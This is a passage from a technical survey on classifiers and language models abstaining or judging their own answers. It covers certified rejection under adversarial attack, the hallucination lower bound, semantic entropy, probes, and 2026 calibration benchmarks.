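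The proof assumes that the second network estimates the ratio accurately on the altered picture, but doesn't show that the network can learn to do so under attack. An opponent who knows the defence can look for a picture on which the estimate is wrong. If the estimate stayed accurate on every altered version within r, and the system still answered the originals, the two scores together would form a robust detector, which Tramèr's reduction would turn into a robust classifier at r/2. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that rejection may face a bottleneck similar to that of robust classification, but argue that a rough estimate of the ratio could be easier to learn.

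An adversarially trained network classified 53.6% of attacked CIFAR-10 pictures correctly. With a threshold on its highest probability that kept 95% of right answers, accuracy among the accepted answers was 57.2%. A perfect estimate of the probability the network gave the true class would have raised this to 88.8%. For an ordinary network, the true-class probability gave 100% accuracy among accepted answers, but that network was right on only 0.22% of the attacked pictures, so it could have answered at most 22 out of 10,000. Accuracy among accepted answers therefore means little without coverage, the share of pictures the network answers.

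Older detectors did much worse on an adversarially trained network. Three detectors that use the network's features had an AUROC of 0.46 to 0.66 against attacks at 8/255.

### Certified rejection

A robustness certificate makes Tramèr's converse practical. The system relies on a proof that no neighbour has a different label, rather than searching for one, and abstains when the proof fails. Randomised smoothing can provide such a proof by adding random noise to many copies of the input and taking the majority answer. *Robust Privacy* (2026) explains that a smoothed classifier may abstain when it can't certify the top class with enough confidence, and that leaving out these abstentions would overstate the guarantee.

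Smoothing takes hundreds of runs per input. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a method meant to be fast enough for a self-driving car. The method uses the margin, which is the gap between the classifier's two highest scores, and a Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the scores can change as the input changes.

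Suppose the margin can change by at most 2 per unit of distance and an opponent can move a picture by at most 0.1. To change the classifier's answer, the opponent must cross a decision boundary, where the margin is zero. The altered picture is then within 0.1 of that boundary, so its margin is at most 0.2. If the system abstains whenever the margin is 0.2 or less, it rejects every attack within the 0.1 limit that changes the answer.

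The system also abstains on unaltered pictures with margins that small. In this simple form, then, it answers only where the classifier is already robust, with a margin large enough to keep the label the same throughout the full radius r. That is more robustness than Tramèr's converse requires. The system doesn't conflict with the reduction, and it helps by catching successful attacks on the remaining pictures.

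A useful global Lipschitz constant is hard to calculate for ordinary networks, so Zhang and colleagues estimate a local one from slightly altered copies of each input. The guarantee covers an attack only if this estimate is large enough. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every adversarial example tested within the radius, but only 62% to 82% of these rejections had a formal guarantee. A more cautious estimate raised that share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but also caused more false alarms and made the detectors slower.

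False alarms can be very common. At a radius of 0.5, one detector rejected 93.6% of unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures. Adversarially training the classifier lowered this to 32.2%, and the detector still caught at least 99% of attacks. With a vision transformer and a radius of 0.1, the false alarm rate was 3.6%, and the detector caught every attack tested. The best earlier detector in that comparison caught 89.5% of attacks, with 11.2% false alarms. How well this kind of rejection works thus depends heavily on the classifier's margins, as expected if the two tasks are closely related.

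### Certified low confidence on unknown inputs

Tramèr's reduction has no correct name to recover when the person in the picture is not in the face-recognition gallery. In this case, a company needs a proof that the classifier's confidence stays low however an attacker alters the picture.

In *Robustness Meets Uncertainty*, Sournac, Ben Jmaa and Braeckeveldt (2026) prove a lemma that shows how such a bound can work, although they apply it to known classes. Their network gives each class a positive number, its evidence plus one, and divides by the total to get probabilities. If altering the input within a given radius changes the logarithm of each number by at most ρ, each probability changes by a factor of at most e^(2ρ). Suppose a stranger's picture gets a highest probability of 0.30 and ρ is 0.2. No alteration within the radius can then raise any probability above 0.45, so a system that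 answers only above 0.8 will abstain on every altered version. This bound covers all alterations within the radius, whereas the OpenMax test used a fixed collection of fooling images.

The guarantee still requires a proof that ρ is small. Sournac and colleagues train the network to reduce the change, which makes a small ρ more likely but doesn't prove it for a particular picture. The bound also covers only the checked neighbourhood of the stranger's picture. A network whose confidence never exceeds 0.3 satisfies the bound for every stranger but is useless for employees, so the guarantee is useful only if the network also performs well on known classes.

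### Harder to fool but worse at ranking

Sournac and colleagues benchmarked adversarial training methods on the same networks, training images and attacks. Several methods raised robust accuracy but made the ranking of answers by confidence worse. A network can therefore make fewer mistakes under attack but be more confident in those that remain, so they pass the abstention threshold and are not rejected.

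To fix this, they train on alterations chosen to change the evidence as much as possible, not just the label. They report a better trade-off between robust accuracy and selective performance than earlier methods achieved. The result is empirical, based on tests against strong known attacks, and doesn't certify individual answers. It is also consistent with the reduction, which allows ranking to improve as long as the improvement doesn't amount to a robust detector with no matching robust classifier.

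### When computing power is limited

Tramèr's proof ignores computing time and assumes small alterations. Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2025), in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?*, limit both sides' computing resources and let the opponent submit any inputs. They point out that Tramèr's reduction doesn't apply there. In their setting, a defence succeeds if its answers are mostly right, or if it flags the opponent's inputs at a noticeably different rate from ordinary ones.

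Every learnable classification task provably has either a defence against manipulated inputs or a single attack that defeats all defenders. The winning side needs roughly the square of the other side's resources. The defence in the proof checks the classifier against a second one and sometimes flags an input when the two disagree. This works only because each input has a single correct label.

Encryption gives an example of the second case. Suppose each input contains an encrypted bit and, next to it, the same bit in plain text. The correct label is the bit that was encrypted, so a classifier can copy the plain one. An opponent then submits inputs whose plain bit is random and unrelated to the encrypted one. Every efficient classifier is wrong on about half of them. No efficient detector can tell these inputs from ordinary ones or judge whether an answer to them is correct, because either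 would require breaking the encryption.

Gluch and colleagues also examine generative tasks, in which a question can have many right answers. Under cryptographic assumptions, they construct a task where a defender who does extra computing after seeing the input withstands opponents who can defeat any fixed model with the same training budget. This bears on the most uncertain step in Tramèr's audit, where he doubts the published detectors partly because nobody knew how to make classifiers more robust by giving them more computing time. The construction shows that extra computing can help in principle, but only on an artificial task that isn't classification. For image classifiers, Gluch and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation by Croce and others in which none of the tested defences that adapt to each input improved on fixed ones, although all took more computing time.

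## Studies of language models judging their own answers

An image classifier chooses from a fixed list of classes, but a language model can answer with any text, so it is impossible to try every answer as one could with 1,000 class names. Several answers may also be right. "Paris" and "the capital is Paris" mean the same thing, so different wording isn't evidence of an error. But checking an answer can take far less work than producing it, as with NP-complete problems.

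### A lower bound on generated errors

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) prove that generating valid answers is, in one sense, harder than recognising them. They divide the plausible answers to each question into valid answers and errors, and define a test in which a judge sees a question with a proposed answer and decides whether the answer is valid. Half of the test cases are valid answers from the training data, and the rest are errors chosen uniformly at random.

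The judge is the language model itself. It accepts an answer if the model would generate that answer with a probability above 1/E, where E is the smallest number of possible errors for any question. The theorem is then

generation error ≥ 2 × judging error − V/E − δ

where V is the largest number of valid answers to any question. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration. It is the gap between how often the model generates answers above the threshold and how often such answers occur in the training data.

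Suppose a model answers questions about people's birthdays, each with one right date and 364 wrong ones. The model has learned 60% of the birthdays, and for the rest it spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates. The judge makes no mistakes on the learned birthdays. On the others, every date has a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects them all, including the right one. It is therefore wrong on half of the test cases for the 40% of birthdays the model hasn't learned, which gives an overall judging error of 20%. Since δ is zero here, the theorem gives a generation error of at least 39.7%, and the actual error is 39.9%.

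The factor of two comes from how the test weights errors. Each wrong answer makes up at most 1/(2E) of the test for its question. If the judge accepts a wrong answer, the model generates it with a probability above 1/E, more than twice its share of the test. If the judge rejects valid answers, the model gives each of them very little probability. A calibrated model must then put the missing probability on other answers below the threshold, and nearly all of those are errors.

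The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, and the bound is useful only if δ is small. Kalai and colleagues argue that δ is usually small after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to imitate a large body of text. If it weren't, rescaling the model's probabilities would reduce the training loss. Later training can make δ large. A model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors, but it has a large δ, so it doesn't contradict the theorem.

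With exactly one right answer among C options, the factor becomes 2(1 − 1/C), which does not depend on δ. It is 1.5 for four options and 1 for two. The value for two options agrees with the earlier result that judging and classifying have the same lowest error with two classes.

### Random errors and the model's own errors

The theorem's test differs from meta-recognition because a correctness predictor has to judge the answers the model actually gives. The table compares the birthday model with a second model that always gives the right date for 90% of people and one particular wrong date for the other 10%.

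| | Generation error | Judging error in the theorem's test | Judging error on the model's own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spreads its probability over all dates for 40% of people | 39.9% | 20% | 0.1% |
| Is certain of a wrong date for 10% of people | 10% | 5% | 10% |

The first model's judge rejects nearly every wrong answer that the model gives, because the model's probabilities are so low wherever it is guessing. The second model's judge accepts every wrong answer. The theorem's test hardly notices, because a random wrong date is seldom the one that the model prefers. (The second model is miscalibrated, with a δ of 0.1, so the bound gives no information about it.)

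The inequality supports the claim that judging randomly chosen wrong answers is easier than generating answers. Whether a model can recognise its own mistakes depends on whether it is uncertain when it makes them, which only experiments can show.

### Asking for the probability that an answer is true

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters. They showed a model a question with one of its own answers, asked whether the answer was true or false, and recorded the probability it gave to "true", which they called P(True).

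Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples improved calibration considerably, but it improved the ranking of correct answers above incorrect ones less. Showing the model five of its own answers to the same question also helped, though less on programs and long mathematical solutions than on short answers. For the largest model, answers with a P(True) above 50% were correct much more often than its answers overall. This difference grew with model size, which Kadavath and colleagues took as a sign that models were getting better at checking answers faster than they were getting better at producing them.

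They also found that a model judges its own answers less accurately than other models' answers. Smaller models' answers were easier to sort into right and wrong, whatever the size of the model judging them. This is the same problem as in the table above, since a model's own mistakes tend to be answers it assigns high probability.

Replacing one option of a multiple-choice question with "none of the above" lowered the models' accuracy and made their calibration worse. Comparing several options is easier than deciding whether any of them is right, as with softmax and unknown classes.

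Many later studies ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This method doesn't require access to the model's internal probabilities, which companies often withhold.

### Measuring agreement in meaning

A model that is guessing often gives a different answer each time it is asked. Asked three times for Adam Kalai's birthday, DeepSeek-V3 gave three different wrong dates. But counting distinct answers to detect guessing doesn't work for free text, because a model may phrase the same right answer in many ways.

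Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, solved this by grouping answers by meaning. Their method has three steps:

1. Sample ten answers to the same question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, according to a second language model or a smaller program trained for this purpose.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

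If all ten answers mean "Paris", the entropy is 0, however the model phrases them. If six answers mean one thing, three mean another and one means something else, the entropy is 0.90. High entropy predicts an error. The method can group answers incorrectly. In one case, it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998" and so treated a consistent answer as uncertain.

Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy over exact wordings. This ranking may have changed since, because the models are now old and had at most 70 billion parameters, and P(True) seemed to improve with size. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, but it takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer.

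### Probes and features of the prompt

The third approach is to train a predictor on labelled answers, as researchers had already done for vision systems and robots. Kadavath and colleagues added a small output layer to a model and trained the whole network to predict, from the question alone, how likely the model was to answer correctly. They obtained the labels by sampling 30 answers per question. The predictor's input doesn't include an answer, so right and wrong answers to the same question get the same score.

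After training on trivia, it worked well on new trivia questions, but how well it worked on other tasks varied. The table gives AUROC for the largest model.

| Test questions | Trained on trivia only | Trained on every task except GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Missing last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
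| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 0.624 | 0.752 |

In the second column, the GSM8K row is the fairest test of transfer because neither predictor had trained on those problems. Training on more varied tasks helped but did not close the gap. Calibration transferred worse than ranking, and on LAMBADA the trivia predictor gave low probabilities to almost everything.

Farquhar and colleagues compared semantic entropy with a simpler probe, a logistic regression on the model's final hidden state. The probe's AUROC averaged 0.687, and it did worse when its training questions came from a different data set than the test questions.

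Mi, Villavicencio and Moosavi (2025), in *From Input Perception to Predictive Insight*, predicted errors without using the answer or the hidden layers. Their features describe the probability the model assigns to each word of the prompt, since an improbable word may signal that the model will misinterpret the sentence. The tasks were to tell literal from figurative language, for example in idioms. For the largest model (14 billion parameters), F1 for detecting errors ranged from 5.7 to 33.5 on four of the five data sets. Adding features computed around the idiom or metaphor raised this range to 11.8 to 40.4.

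On the fifth data set, F1 was 88.3, but three crude baselines all scored 87.8. A rule that flags every answer would also score 87.8 if the model were wrong 78% of the time, so the high F1 is probably due to a hard data set rather than a good predictor. Smaller models likewise had higher scores on most tasks because they make more errors. The prompt alone therefore seems to contain some evidence about errors, but too little to predict the larger models' errors reliably.

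### Evaluations from 2026

In *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026) tested three open models that write out long chains of reasoning before answering. They compared the models' stated confidence with agreement, the share of samples that give the most common answer. They didn't need to group answers by meaning because most of the questions were multiple choice. The table gives average AUROC over 17 tasks in three fields.

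| Score | Samples | Mathematics | Other sciences | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.713 | 0.738 | 0.685 |
| Stated confidence | 8 | 0.814 | 0.783 | 0.726 |
| Agreement | 2 | 0.706 | 0.666 | 0.633 |
| Agreement | 8 | 0.794 | 0.755 | 0.713 |
| Average of the two | 2 | 0.842 | 0.802 | 0.749 |
| Average of the two | 8 | 0.884 | 0.820 | 0.770 |

Combining stated confidence with agreement between samples worked better with two samples than either score alone did with eight. This is probably partly because two samples can only agree or disagree, which leaves most answers tied, and stated confidence breaks the ties. Comparisons between different numbers of samples need some care because the scores are for the most common answer, which can change as samples are added. Law was the hardest subject, with an AUROC of 0.574 for a single stated confidence.

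*Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) includes larger commercial models. On one of its benchmarks, the two scores compare as follows:

| Model | Stated confidence: AUROC | Calibration error | Agreement of ten samples: AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.774 | 0.260 | 0.870 | 0.076 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.882 | 0.138 | 0.909 | 0.053 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.827 | 0.196 | 0.919 | 0.036 |
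| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.895 | 0.036 | 0.865 | 0.132 |

These are good rankings, similar to or better than those of the 523 ImageNet classifiers, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison. Agreement was the better score for three of the models and stated confidence for the fourth, so a developer has to test both. The results also depend on the questions. On another benchmark, one model's stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.587.

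*ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested the stated confidence of 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. It used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one), so lower is better. Guessing among four options with a stated confidence of 25% gives 0.1875, and five of the models did worse than that. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite did worst, with 0.367. The one human volunteer, who had internet access and a minute per question, scored 0.105.

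The Brier score improves with accuracy as well as self-knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was right on 82.7% of the questions, so it would have scored 0.143 by stating 82.7% every time. Its actual confidences improved on this by 28%. The volunteer was right on 70.5%, so a constant confidence would have scored 0.208, and the volunteer's actual confidences improved on that by half. (The volunteer's published scores by category average 66%, which would make the improvement slightly larger.) The volunteer's confidences therefore distinguished right from wrong answers better than Gemini's, even though their Brier scores were nearly tied. One person and 200 questions are too few to show that people in general do this better than the models.

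A model can also judge its own answers well on one kind of question and badly on another. In *The Metacognitive Probe* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash's stated confidence correlated moderately with its accuracy on one task (0.55). On another task, which had twelve factual questions, it stated a confidence of 100 for eleven answers and 95 for the other, whether they were right or wrong.

Kalai and colleagues think models make confident errors partly because of how developers grade them. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine give no credit for "I don't know", so a model that guesses scores higher than one that abstains. They propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds some level t, and subtracting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. At t = 0.9 the penalty is 9 points, so answering raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. This is an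 application of Chow's rule. If they are right, some confident errors result from what training rewards and aren't evidence that it is difficult for models to judge their own answers.

### Repeated errors and self-correction

Agreement between samples can't reveal errors that the model makes every time, the counterpart of lookalikes in face recognition. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in all ten trials, although there is only one. With two distinct answers, semantic entropy is at most 0.69, which is lower than for many questions on which the most common answer is right. Farquhar and colleagues state that their method doesn't help with such systematic errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data.

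Training a model to predict its own accuracy doesn't necessarily make its confidence reliable. *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* (2026) reports on ten open models trained on questions from science, medicine and arithmetic. On questions similar to the training data, the models' confidence followed their accuracy. On more distant questions, it followed the consistency of their answers instead, which is misleading when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer.

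Self-correction requires a model to judge its answer and also to find a better one if the answer is wrong. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Jie Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 review and revise their answers to reasoning problems without outside feedback, and accuracy generally fell.

A moderately good judge can produce this result. Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, and on review it flags as doubtful 12 of its 20 wrong answers and 16 of its 80 right ones. If it then corrects 4 of the 12 but changes 8 of the 16 to wrong answers, accuracy falls to 76%. The same flags would still be useful for abstention, since 64 of the 72 unflagged answers, or 89%, are right.

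Those models are old, and newer ones do much of their checking before they answer. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, counts letters reliably by spelling out the word and examining each letter. More computation can therefore remove some errors that a simpler model repeats. It helps here because the question contains all the information needed to check the answer, unlike a question about a stranger's birthday.

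### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can judge the model's answer, so the model doesn't have to. If a model writes a function in Python, a developer can run it on inputs with known outputs. If it writes a proof in a formal language, a proof checker can verify that every step follows from the rules.

If the checker has no faults, a formal proof that passes is a certificate in the strict sense. It guarantees the formal statement, but someone still has to check that this statement expresses the original question. Program tests guarantee less. A sorting function might pass on three short lists and fail on an empty one, so passing the tests is evidence that the program is correct but doesn't certify it for all inputs.

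An external check also makes it practical to search among a few of the model's answers. If each answer independently has a 20% chance of being right, ten answers will include at least one right answer 89% of the time, and a perfect checker will find it. Without a checker, the usual method is to take the most common answer. That fails if the model gives the right answer 20% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time.

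Factual questions lie in between. A model can search for a birthday, but the source may be wrong or the search may find nothing. Kalai and colleagues point out that the usual grading still rewards a guess in that case. They also note that a system could avoid false answers altogether by answering a fixed set of questions from a database, using a calculator for arithmetic, and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Its answers would be as reliable as the database, but it would answer very few questions.
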